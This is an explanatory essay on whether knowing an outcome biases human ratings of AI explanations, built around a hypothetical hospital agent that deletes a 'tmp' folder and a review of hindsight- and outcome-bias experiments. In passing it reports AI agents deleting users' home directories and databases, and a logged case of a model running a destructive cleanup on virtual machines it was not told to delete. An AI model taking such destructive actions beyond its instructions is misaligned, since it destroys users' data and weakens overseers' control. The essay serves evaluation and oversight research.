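# Outcome knowledge and bias in human evaluation of AI explanations

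## The question and its terms

Developers have built several kinds of explanation for why an AI system gave an answer or took an action. The people who evaluate these explanations often have *outcome knowledge*, meaning that while rating they know whether the output turned out to be harmful or benign, correct or incorrect. Experiments going back to the 1970s show that such knowledge changes how people judge past events and other people's decisions. The open question is whether it also changes how people rate AI explanations, and when such a change is an error.

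Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text, to free some disk space. The agent finds a large folder and sees that its name starts with "tmp" and its date is two years old. It writes that the folder looks temporary, then deletes it. In one version of this story nobody needed the folder, and in another it held the only copy of a set of patient records. Before deleting the folder, the agent had looked at the same information and written the same text in both versions.

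Deletions like this do happen. *Incident 1671* (2026) in the AI Incident Database records investor Matt Shumer's report that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that in most such cases the model was trying to set up a temporary directory and deleted the home directory by "honest mistake" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A reviewer can see this kind of mistake in the command itself, and can call it an error whatever the files were worth. The hospital's folder is harder to judge because the command did exactly what the agent's text described, and the only doubt is whether a name and a date were enough to justify the deletion.

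### What people rate

A *written explanation* is ordinary prose about why the system did what it did. The agent might tell the hospital that it removed an old temporary folder to recover space. A system can write its explanation after the outcome is known, and the outcome may then shape the wording. Hughes-Castleberry's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports on an agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds and afterwards wrote the admission quoted in the headline.

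An *attribution* is a score or highlight showing how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers often draw it as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the text or image. In the folder example, the map might highlight "tmp" and the date.

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer or action. Because the trace is written first, the outcome cannot have influenced it. This makes traces convenient for studying outcome knowledge, since a researcher can change the outcome and keep the trace the same.

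An evaluator might rate an explanation for *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to a person, or for *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reports what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized many researchers for conflating the two, and gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The worst case may be that the judge mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's real reasoning.

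Plausibility depends partly on the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats it as relative to the user's knowledge and biases, and therefore as measurable through user studies. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people judge a model's steps by comparing them with the steps they think are correct. So "it looked temporary" will probably convince a reader less once they have heard about the patient records. This drop in plausibility isn't strictly a mistake, because the explanation has become less convincing to that reader. But it is a mistake for a researcher to treat the drop as a fact about the explanation or the method that generated it.

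Faithfulness is different because the ending came after the deletion and cannot have caused it. If the name and the date caused the deletion in the benign story, they also caused it in the harmful one. A rater who scores the same trace as less faithful after the bad ending has therefore made an error, unless the ending reveals something about how the agent works.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection. People who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need it, and whatever question they are asked, people report plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg would also keep known right answers out of the test, since these bring in people's views of what the model *should* have done.

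The usual alternative is to intervene on the input and watch the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two common measures. Write *s(x)* for the probability the model gives to its output on the full input *x*, and *R* for the part of the input that the explanation picks out:

- comprehensiveness = *s(x)* − *s(x with R removed)*, where higher is better
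- sufficiency = *s(x)* − *s(R alone)*, where lower is better

Suppose the agent chooses deletion with probability 0.9 on the full listing, 0.3 with the folder's name blanked out, and 0.8 when it sees only the name. A highlight on the name then scores well on both measures, with 0.6 for comprehensiveness and 0.1 for sufficiency. Neither calculation uses the patient records. However, Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

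A similar test works for traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) scores a reasoning step by sampling many continuations from just before and just after it, then measuring how much the share that reach the same final answer changes. If the agent deletes the folder about as often without the sentence on the date as with it, that sentence mattered little, however sensible it reads.

Evaluators may also ask whether the decision was *sound*, given what the agent knew or could easily have found out. Deleting a folder based only on its name and date may be reckless on a hospital server, particularly if opening it would have taken a second. It may be fine on a machine with nightly backups. A rater can defend either view, but has to hold the same one for both endings.

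Finally, an explanation can be more or less *useful*. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) values explanations by how much they could improve someone's decisions, so outcomes properly count here. A trace that lets an operator stop a deletion is more useful when the folder is important. But usefulness is little evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the model worked.

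### Three biases that look alike

Suppose reviewers rate the agent's trace six out of ten when nobody needed the folder, and four when it contained the patient records. The two-point gap is an *outcome effect*, the measured difference in ratings between good and bad outcomes, whether or not it is an error. *Outcome bias* is the narrower term for rating the quality of a decision, or of the reasoning behind it, by how it turned out when the outcome adds no relevant information. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) points out that a bad result can be fair evidence that the decision maker knew of a danger, so an effect alone does not establish a bias. In the folder case, reviewers have the trace and everything the agent looked at, so the outcome adds little information.

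*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome, after learning that it happened, to have been more predictable than it was. A reviewer who would have put the chance of anything important in that folder at 2 percent before the loss now feels that any sensible person would have said 20. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three levels of the bias: people misremember their own forecast ("I said those folders were risky"), come to see the event as inevitable, or believe that they themselves could have foreseen it. They also distinguish the bias from ordinary learning. The hospital is right to use the loss in deciding what agents may delete from now on, but wrong if it treats the contents of the folder as information the agent already had.

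Hindsight bias alone can produce a harsh rating, because a reviewer who comes to believe that a folder had a 20 percent chance of holding patient records would reasonably call deleting it reckless. With outcome bias, a reviewer may accept that the chance was 2 percent and still mark the reasoning down because of what followed. Baron and Hershey ruled out hindsight bias as the explanation by telling participants the probabilities, and ratings still followed the outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reran their first experiment with 692 people.

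*Belief bias* is judging an argument or explanation by whether one already believes its conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed logically. Students accepted believable conclusions 92 percent of the time, whether or not the argument was valid. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 46 percent of the time when the argument was valid and 8 percent of the time when it was invalid.

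*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) uses this example: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. Many people accept the argument as valid because roses are flowers, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The agent's trace, read as a deduction, has the same gap. Temporary folders have names like this, this folder has a name like this, therefore it is temporary. Readers are less likely to notice the gap if they think the folder *was* temporary, and will probably notice it at once if they have just heard about the patient records.

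Belief bias, however, can occur without knowledge of the outcome. A system administrator who has deleted a thousand "tmp" folders without trouble may approve the trace before learning what happened. Learning the outcome then gives the administrator a belief about the conclusion, so a reader cannot tell from the rating alone which bias affected it.

Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, believable conclusions made people more willing to say "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If outcome knowledge affects explanation ratings in the same way, it would make reviewers harsher or more lenient toward good and bad traces alike, but would mostly preserve how they rank them. This is an inference from logic puzzles, as the meta-analysis did not include explanations of AI outputs.

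### Told or worked out, wrong or harmful

A rater could not tell from the trace that the folder held patient records, so someone has to disclose it. With other outputs, raters can learn the outcome themselves. For example, a person checking an AI's arithmetic can do the sum and gain outcome knowledge that nobody disclosed.

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) asked people to predict the answers of a reading-comprehension model, whether right or wrong. One of their models followed a crude word-matching rule and was usually wrong. Without explanations, participants picked the true answer 48 percent of the time and the model's actual answer 16 percent, because they relied on their own reading of the passage. AI evaluators show a related bias. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models that graded solutions often solved the problem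 themselves first, and then endorsed flawed steps towards the answer they had confirmed.

*Blinding* means withholding information, here chiefly the outcome, from an evaluator until they have recorded a judgment. This is simple with a case file, because the ending can be left out. It doesn't work for a sum, because a competent rater can calculate the answer themselves.

An output is *wrong* if it is incorrect and *harmful* if somebody suffers because of it. The agent's conclusion that the folder was temporary was wrong if the folder held permanent records, but with a backup the hospital would only have spent an hour restoring files. A correct conclusion can also lead to harm. The folder may be temporary, as the agent concluded, but deleting it could still harm a patient if a running program needs it to finish processing the patient's scan.

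OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two scores for a test of whether coding models overwrite the user's data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the data alone, but only 0.44 for leaving it alone and completing the task correctly.

Harm and conduct can also be judged separately. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) includes the harm in its title. OpenAI, by contrast, grades misaligned behavior in its internal coding traffic by what the model did. Its second-highest grade covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The definition does not depend on whether anyone needed the data. In one logged case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. The model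 clearly exceeded its instructions, though it remained uncertain whether any work was lost.

The difference between wrong and harmful matters for the study of bias because a wrong answer carries some information about the reasoning. If a chain of deductions ends in a falsehood, at least one premise or step was bad, although flawed reasoning can still reach a correct answer, as *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out. A harmful outcome does not prove that the reasoning was bad, because a sensible decision under uncertainty will sometimes end badly. Harm may also provoke anger and a wish to assign blame, which a wrong sum rarely does. Most of the available evidence concerns human decisions or correct and incorrect answers, not harmful AI outputs.

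### Where evaluators know the outcome

In user studies, researchers show people a model's outputs with explanations and ask them to rate or use the explanations. Participants often know the right answer or can guess it. If this distorts their ratings, researchers can choose the wrong explanation method. González and colleagues compared two ways of highlighting words and found that the better one changed when the model stopped answering as people expected.

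Outcome bias matters more when developers use the ratings to train a model. If labellers approve any reasoning that led to a good result, training will reward luck as well as skill. For example, if an agent chose which folders to delete by their names and dates, and most of the deletions turned out to be harmless, labellers would keep approving that reasoning until the agent deleted a folder that someone needed.

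Incident reviewers nearly always know the outcome, because the harm is the reason for the review, and they never see the same trace with a benign ending. They may then blame reasoning that their colleagues would have passed the week before, or dismiss as rare something the agent does every day. One way to find out how often a model acts the same way is *replay*, which means running it again from the same or a reconstructed situation. OpenAI does this with recorded coding sessions, using a second model to imitate the responses of the computer's tools. The imitation is fairly good. When a grader had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the replayed one 42 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. If the hospital's agent deleted the folder without looking inside in 95 replays out of 100, reviewers could assess that habit without considering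 what the folder held.

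## How a known outcome changes the judgment of a decision

Hindsight bias can lower a rating in steps. A reviewer who knows that the folder held patient records overestimates how likely the loss was, then judges the agent negligent for not looking inside, and then rates its reasoning lower. Only the first step is an error. The reviewer raises the estimate without having learned anything new about what the agent could see.

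Psychologists have tested each link of this chain, but on decisions made by people such as farmers, parents and physicians. Nobody in these experiments rated an AI system's explanation, so what follows about the hospital's agent is inference. The evidence also leaves a gap between probability and the quality of the thinking. The experiments that traced the path from probability to negligence ended with questions about wrongness, blame and punishment, and in those that included questions about the quality of the thinking, the researchers had fixed the probability in advance.

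### An outcome looks likelier once it has happened

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 soldiers but fought on ground that suited them. A foresight group read the passage and estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Each of four hindsight groups read the same passage plus a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true. They made the same four estimates "in the light of the information appearing in the passage".

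Three of the four hindsight groups therefore read a false ending. This rules out the explanation that the passage simply pointed to what really happened, since it cannot have pointed to all four outcomes. The foresight group put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent, while the group told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. For a Gurka victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, giving 24 such comparisons. In all 24, the group told of an outcome rated it more likely than the foresight group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and its odds roughly doubled. The less likely an outcome had seemed in foresight, the more its odds rose in proportion. This is worrying for accident reviews, because accidents usually seem unlikely beforehand.

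The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Readers who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, and readers who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. An attribution is also a claim about which facts mattered. A reviewer might find a highlight on "tmp" convincing after a harmless deletion and unconvincing after a harmful one. But Fischhoff's students were judging what decided a war, and people may not judge the influences on a model in the same way.

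Fischhoff was cautious about calling the shift an error, because no one knows the true chance of a British victory in 1814, and a reader may reasonably learn something about colonial wars from how one of them ended. His stronger evidence of an error is that people did not notice the shift, and so overestimated what they would have known if they had not been told the outcome.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) reran Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. (*d* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The other two, from 2024 and 2025, also looked at depressive symptoms, and the entry records both as failures. The bias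 does not depend on this one procedure. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 scholarly papers that deal with it, in fields from labor disputes to auditing. Its size in any new setting, including the review of AI explanations, is still an open question.

### Where the feeling of "obvious" comes from

The three levels of hindsight bias described earlier (misremembering a forecast, seeing the event as inevitable, believing one could have foreseen it) have partly different causes, which Roese and Vohs group as cognitive, metacognitive and motivational.

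People who cannot remember an old estimate rebuild it from what they now know, which is one cognitive cause of hindsight bias. New information also strengthens memories that fit it. In one study, people who learned that a company's stock had risen or fallen mostly thought of things that matched the change. People then build a causal story, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. Even a surprising outcome can increase the bias if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise.

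A reasoning trace gives reviewers much of the story behind an outcome. "It saw an old folder, assumed it was temporary and never opened it" is a short, coherent account of how the records were lost. A clear trace might therefore make the loss seem more inevitable than it would with no trace. Nobody in this literature has tested this, but it would be easy to do by showing some reviewers the trace and the deletion, and others only the deletion.

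The metacognitive cause of hindsight bias is the ease with which explanations come to mind. People who had to give two explanations of what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Two explanations come to mind easily, and people mistake that ease for certainty. When researchers encouraged participants to attribute the ease to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared.

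Motives can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. People like the world to be predictable, which makes the bias stronger. They also like to think well of themselves, so people who had control over a failure tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew. If this carries over to AI agents, the engineers who built the hospital's agent could underestimate how foreseeable the deletion was, while an outside reviewer could overestimate it.

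According to Roese and Vohs, the memory processes mostly distort people's recollection of their own forecasts, the storytelling mostly makes the outcome seem inevitable, and ease and motives mostly affect what people believe they could have foreseen. A reviewer who never made a forecast about the folder has none to misremember, so the concern is that the outcome will seem inevitable or foreseeable. Expertise may not protect against this bias. A 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but a 2004 meta-analysis with more studies and a stricter definition of an expert found no relation.

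### From probability to negligence

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants in total. The main story concerns Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in past years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In the neutral ending, the river stays low. In the bad ending, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

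In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending. They estimated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view" and said whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect no flood. They then rated whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved. The bad ending made every judgment harsher, with effects of 0.66 for the objective chance of a flood, 0.78 for her reasons, 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment. Participants who read the remark that nobody saw the storm coming thought she had worse reasons for expecting a dry year, although the remark should, if anything, have excused her.

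Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through intermediate variables. Once they accounted for Ms. Russel's apparent reasons and her negligence, the ending had no significant direct effect on blame. It seems that most people blamed her more because they thought she should have known. For punishment, however, only about a third of the effect passed through probability and negligence, and the rest came directly from the deaths.

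An earlier set of studies found much the same path. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, told 566 people about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. When she returns, he has either drowned or is standing where she left him. People who read that he had drowned put the chance of an accident at 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent for the others. They also agreed more strongly that she should have believed an accident was likely, but the two groups gave similar answers about what she knew and believed.

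That last result counts against the theory that evaluators project their own knowledge of the outcome onto the person they are judging. Evaluators seem to accept what the person knew, but change their minds about what the person *ought* to have known. A reasoning trace can show a reviewer that an agent had seen only a name and a date, but it cannot show how much the agent should have worried about them, and knowing the outcome can still change the reviewer's judgment of that. So giving reviewers a complete trace may do little to prevent the bias.

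Kneer and Machery's second story is even closer to the hospital's case. A toymaker buys paint from a company that once had a lead problem, believes the problem is over, and does not test the paint. In one version the paint contains lead and three children die. In the other it contains no lead. Whether the paint was safe was already a fact when he decided, just as the folder already held the records when the agent deleted it. The ending moved estimates of the chance of lead by 0.77, compared with 0.41 in the bath story. The two stories differ in too many ways to tell what caused the larger shift.

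A well-known weakness of mediation analysis is that it relies on correlations between answers that the same people gave in one sitting. Someone who is already angry with Ms. Russel may give a higher probability of a flood to justify the anger. Kneer and Skoczeń always asked about probability first, which makes this less visible but doesn't rule it out. An experiment described below provides more convincing evidence, because the gap in judged negligence shrank when Kneer and Skoczeń told participants the probability.

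### The same thinking gets a worse rating

In the flood story, the outcome affected blame by changing how likely people judged the flood to be. Baron and Hershey prevented this in their five studies by telling participants the odds and everything else the decision-maker knew. Any remaining difference between judgments made after good and bad outcomes would be a direct effect of the outcome.

In the first study, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 ("clearly correct"). Baron and Hershey told them to evaluate the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it. One case was a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The decision to operate scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such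 pairs, the average gap was 0.70. The students gave the successful case the higher rating in 44 percent of the comparisons and the lower one in 9 percent. They rated both cases the same in the rest, and many said they had remembered an earlier answer and repeated it.

The students may have suspected that a physician whose patient died was a bad surgeon, or had known something that the description left out. Baron and Hershey tested this in a later study by stating that someone else performed the operation and that the physician had no other relevant information. They also discarded the ratings of anyone who said that outcomes should count. A smaller gap remained, and it also appeared in predictions of the physician's future competence.

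Money gambles leave even less room for hidden information. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So they also gave him credit for avoiding a loss. Similarly, an agent that left the folder alone might get a better rating for its reasoning if the folder turned out to hold patient records.

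Baron and Hershey's last study measured trust. It asked 111 students to imagine a partner who twice chooses a deck to draw a card from. Each time, the student and the partner get $20 each if the card is red. One deck is ordinary, half red and half black, and the other has an unknown mix. If the partner drew from the unknown deck first and won, switching to the ordinary deck was a slight mistake, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red cards. If the first card was black, switching was right. A partner who switched after losing had therefore decided better than one who switched after winning. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

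Baron and Hershey suggested that people judge decisions by their results, even when they have all the facts, because this is a good rule in ordinary life and they carry it over to cases where it does not apply. They also suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, as a death on the operating table does to the risk of surgery. Participants' ratings of each argument's importance shifted in this way for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests. Baron and Hershey had no explanation for the difference.

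*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication with 692 people, gives more precise estimates than a sample of 20 students can. Aiyer and colleagues preregistered the study and showed each person the bypass case with only one ending. Physicians' decisions scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, an effect of 1.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.26). When patients made the decision themselves, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, an effect of 0.77 (0.62 to 0.93). Both effects are large, but they come from a single case.

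The replication also makes it less clear that people are failing by their own standards. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in the first study said that outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 people said this, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that one should "definitely" take the outcome into account. Some may have been thinking of the outcomes that a physician ought to consider in advance, which would be reasonable. Others may believe that results matter most. Among the 44 who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, but the interval was wide (0.21 to 1.08) because the group was so small.

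Neither study included a group that learned no outcome, so the gap could come from failures lowering the ratings, successes raising them, or both. If it comes mostly from failures, incident reviewers are judging AI explanations too harshly. If it comes mostly from successes, labellers are approving careless reasoning that happened to end well.

### Judging both endings side by side

Most of these participants saw only one ending, as a real reviewer does. Kneer and Machery compared this *between-subjects* design, where different people judge the two endings, with a *within-subjects* design, where the same people judge both. When different people read about the mother whose child drowned and the mother whose child was safe, the outcome effect was 0.44 for how wrong she was, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. When 95 people read both stories together, the effects fell to 0.16, 0.24 and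 0.47. In this group, 89 percent rated the two mothers as equally wrong and 87 percent as equally blameworthy, but only 64 percent thought they deserved equal punishment.

Kneer and Skoczeń turned this comparison into a test for bias. If people believed that a flood shows floods were likely, then on seeing two identical farmers, one with a flood and one without, they should give the flooded farmer a higher probability. About 80 percent gave both farmers the same probability, to within five points on the slider, and about as many gave them the same negligence. Roughly half gave them different punishments. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the effects on probability and negligence are errors by people's own standards. They are more tentative about blame, and they think punishment, as people ordinarily understand it, depends on results.

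One limit of the test is that a participant who sees two stories that differ only in the ending can easily guess what the researcher is testing, and may give matching answers to look consistent. Kneer and Skoczeń accept that some biases may survive a side-by-side comparison. Agreement among participants also does not show whether an outcome is ever fair evidence about a decision, which depends on what else the evaluator knows. Still, given the drop, a study of AI explanations that shows each participant the same trace with both endings will probably underestimate the effect on a reviewer who sees only the harmful one.

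### What helps

Telling people to ignore the outcome does not work well. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Explaining the bias worked no better in an attempt by Pohl and Hell (1996) that Kneer and Skoczeń mention. People also do not reliably notice the bias in themselves. Four students in Baron and Hershey's first study said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had given higher ratings to the successes, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

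Kneer and Skoczeń tried three remedies that change the task. In the first, participants estimated the chance of a flood before they learned the ending, so that the early estimate might anchor the later one. In the second, they read both possible endings and then learned which had occurred. In the third, they read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5 percent. The table gives the size of the outcome effect (*d*) in the flood story, with "n.s." where the effect was not significant.

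| Judgment | No remedy | Estimate first | Both endings | Expert's 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective chance of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | n.s. | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Her reasons to expect none | 0.78 | 0.49 | n.s. | 0.25 (n.s.) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | n.s. | 0.28 (n.s.) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The experiment with both endings had its own comparison group, which showed effects of 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment. Reading both endings therefore cut the effect on blame by about half and the effect on punishment by nearly two-thirds. Kneer and Skoczeń also repeated the experiments with a second story, about a driver who speeds through a junction, and pooled the results. Reading both endings and hearing from the expert each reduced the effect on probability, negligence, blame and punishment. Estimating first reduced it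 for the person's apparent reasons and for punishment, but not reliably for the objective probability, negligence or blame. No remedy removed the effect on punishment, which stayed above 0.56 standard deviations in the pooled results for every design.

The weak result for estimating first is disappointing, because it is the easiest remedy to build into a review. However, these participants recorded only a probability before learning the outcome and gave all their other ratings afterward. The experiment did not test having people record the rating itself before learning the outcome, which would blind them for that rating.

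Slovic and Fischhoff showed in 1977 that people who learn a scientific result tend to think it was predictable, and that this effect shrinks when they have to consider how the research could have turned out differently. In a later study, *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, online workers and psychology students read about four psychological studies without the results, with the results, or with the results and an explanation. All participants also had to explain alternative results, and they showed little sign of any form of hindsight bias. The researchers speculate that explaining alternatives removed the bias. That is possible, but because every group did this task, the study cannot show whether the task removed the bias or there was none to begin with.

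Roese and Vohs consider this strategy, which they call "consider the opposite", consistently effective, but they warn that it can backfire if people have to find too many alternatives, because struggling to think of a tenth makes the real outcome seem more certain. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three at most. They also warn that the content of the alternative matters. Imagining that a tennis player might have won makes her defeat seem less inevitable, but imagining that she would have won *if she had trained harder* can make the bias worse, because it supplies a neat cause for the defeat.

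The second kind of thought comes naturally after an accident. "If the agent had opened the folder, the records would be safe" may well be true and useful for deciding what the agent should do next time, but it is likely to do harm as a remedy for hindsight bias. A better prompt would ask the reviewer to describe two ways a folder with this name and date could have turned out to be worthless.

The expert's figure had the clearest effect on judged probability, and it also helps address the doubt about mediation. The researchers used it to control the probability directly, and the gap in judged negligence fell from 0.61 to a non-significant 0.28. This supports the view that judged probability drives judgments of negligence, although with only 169 participants, the remaining gap could still be real.

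Even so, more than half the participants put the objective chance of a flood above the 5 percent that the expert had given them. The same may have happened in Baron and Hershey's studies, which also told people the odds. Their students were told that 8 percent of bypass patients die, but after reading that this patient died, some may have decided that *his* risk was higher. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that participants may not believe what they are told, and argue that this would still be a bias if they had no good reason for their disbelief. But if participants did disbelieve the odds, part of what looks like a direct effect of the outcome would be hindsight bias. The gambles are less open to this objection, since the participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result.

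Kneer and Skoczeń warn that such a powerful remedy gives a lot of influence to whoever picks the expert. The equivalent figure for the hospital would be how often old folders with "tmp" in their names hold something people still need. Whoever counts them would have to decide which folders are similar enough to include. If they decide after the loss, knowing what the deleted folder held, hindsight can affect the count as well.

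## When an outcome is fair evidence about the reasoning behind it

Reviewers are sometimes right to lower a rating after a bad outcome. If careless agents delete important folders more often than careful ones do, deleting an important folder is some evidence of carelessness. A reviewer who cannot see everything the agent did should take that evidence into account. An outcome effect is an error only if the rating moved further than the evidence justified.

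The arguments on this question come mostly from law and philosophy, and the experiments are about human decisions, so applying them to an AI agent's reasoning is an extrapolation.

### How far a rating should move

Suppose the hospital's reviewers have the text in which the agent called the folder temporary, but no log of its commands. Sometimes the agent also checks whether anyone still uses a folder, without mentioning the check. Here, its reasoning counts as careful if it made that check, and careless if it relied on the name and date alone. From past cases, the reviewers believe 80 percent of deletions with text like this are careful. They also believe a careful deletion destroys something important 2 percent of the time, and a careless one 10 percent. These numbers are made up, but researchers could estimate the harm rates by replaying a real agent many times.

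Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the reasoning was careful once the reviewers know that harm followed:

P(careful | harm) = P(harm | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(harm)

The vertical bar means "given". Harm can follow either kind of reasoning, so P(harm) is (0.02 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.016 + 0.020 = 0.036. The answer is 0.016 ÷ 0.036, or about 0.44.

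In 1,000 such deletions, the 800 careful ones lead to 16 losses and the 200 careless ones lead to 20. Only 16 of the 36 deletions that caused a loss were therefore careful. Of the 964 harmless deletions, 784 were careful, so learning that a deletion was harmless raises a reviewer's probability of care from 0.80 to just 0.81.

Suppose the reviewers would give careful reasoning 8 out of 10 and careless reasoning 3, and would average the two scores, weighted by probability, when unsure which kind they are reading. They should rate this text 7.0 before they know the outcome, 5.2 after a loss and 7.1 after a harmless deletion. A gap of nearly two points between the two outcomes can therefore be fair. But almost all of it should come from lowering the rating after a loss, because most deletions are harmless whether or not the agent was careful. Reviewers who gave the text a 9 after a harmless deletion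 would be rewarding luck.

The formula also does not include the size of the loss. Losing 10,000 patients' records should lower the rating no more than losing ten, unless carelessness makes large losses especially likely.

*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) makes a similar argument about American courts, which often exclude outcomes as irrelevant. In Wittlin's example, half of 200 decisions are good. Three-quarters of the good ones turn out well, and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. A bad outcome then raises the probability of a bad decision from 50 to 75 percent, and a good outcome lowers it to 25 percent. A good outcome is much more informative here than in the hospital's case, because bad decisions usually end badly.

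Wittlin adds a condition for using an outcome to judge whether someone estimated a risk reasonably. The outcome has to suggest that the estimate was wrong, and that error has to suggest that the estimate was unreasonable. The second step can fail if, for example, old "tmp" folders on this server hold important files far more often than anyone could have known. The loss would then be evidence that the risk was high, but not that the agent reasoned badly.

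### When the outcome should make no difference

Suppose the reviewers now receive a complete log showing that the agent checked for recent use. If this raises their probability that the agent was careful to 0.99, a loss should lower it only to 0.95. If they are certain it was careful, a loss should not lower it at all. If the log shows that the agent skipped the check, a harmless outcome gives them no reason to think otherwise. The outcome should stop affecting their judgment once the trace and any other records show everything that separates careful from careless reasoning.

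Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to meet this condition. They distinguished *Actor Information*, which only the decision maker has, from *Judge Information*, which only the evaluator has, and *Joint Information*, which both have. The outcome is Judge Information, and it can fairly affect an evaluation if it is evidence of Actor Information. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by telling participants the odds and everything else the decision maker knew.

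In some of the cases, a physician must choose between two tests to tell apart two equally likely diseases. Participants learned how accurate each test was and how often each treatment worked. With these figures, either test leads to a cure about 59 percent of the time, so neither choice is better. When the chosen test pointed to the first disease, students rated the choice, on the scale from −3 to 3, at −0.07 if the treatment succeeded and −1.30 if it failed.

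A student who could not do this calculation might reasonably treat the failure as a weak clue that the physician had picked the worse test. Someone who thought it equally likely that the chosen test led to a cure 55 percent or 63 percent of the time should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to about 55 percent after one failure. That change seems too small to justify a drop of more than a point.

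Economists have tested the condition with effort instead of probabilities. In Brownback and Kuhn's (2019) *Understanding outcome bias*, some participants judged the effort of others, whose results depended on both effort and luck. The judges could observe effort perfectly, so the results gave them no further information about it, but luck still biased their judgments. Judges who could choose whether to receive information about luck did not avoid it. Using independent third parties as judges did not solve the problem either.

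### Is hindsight bias really a bias?

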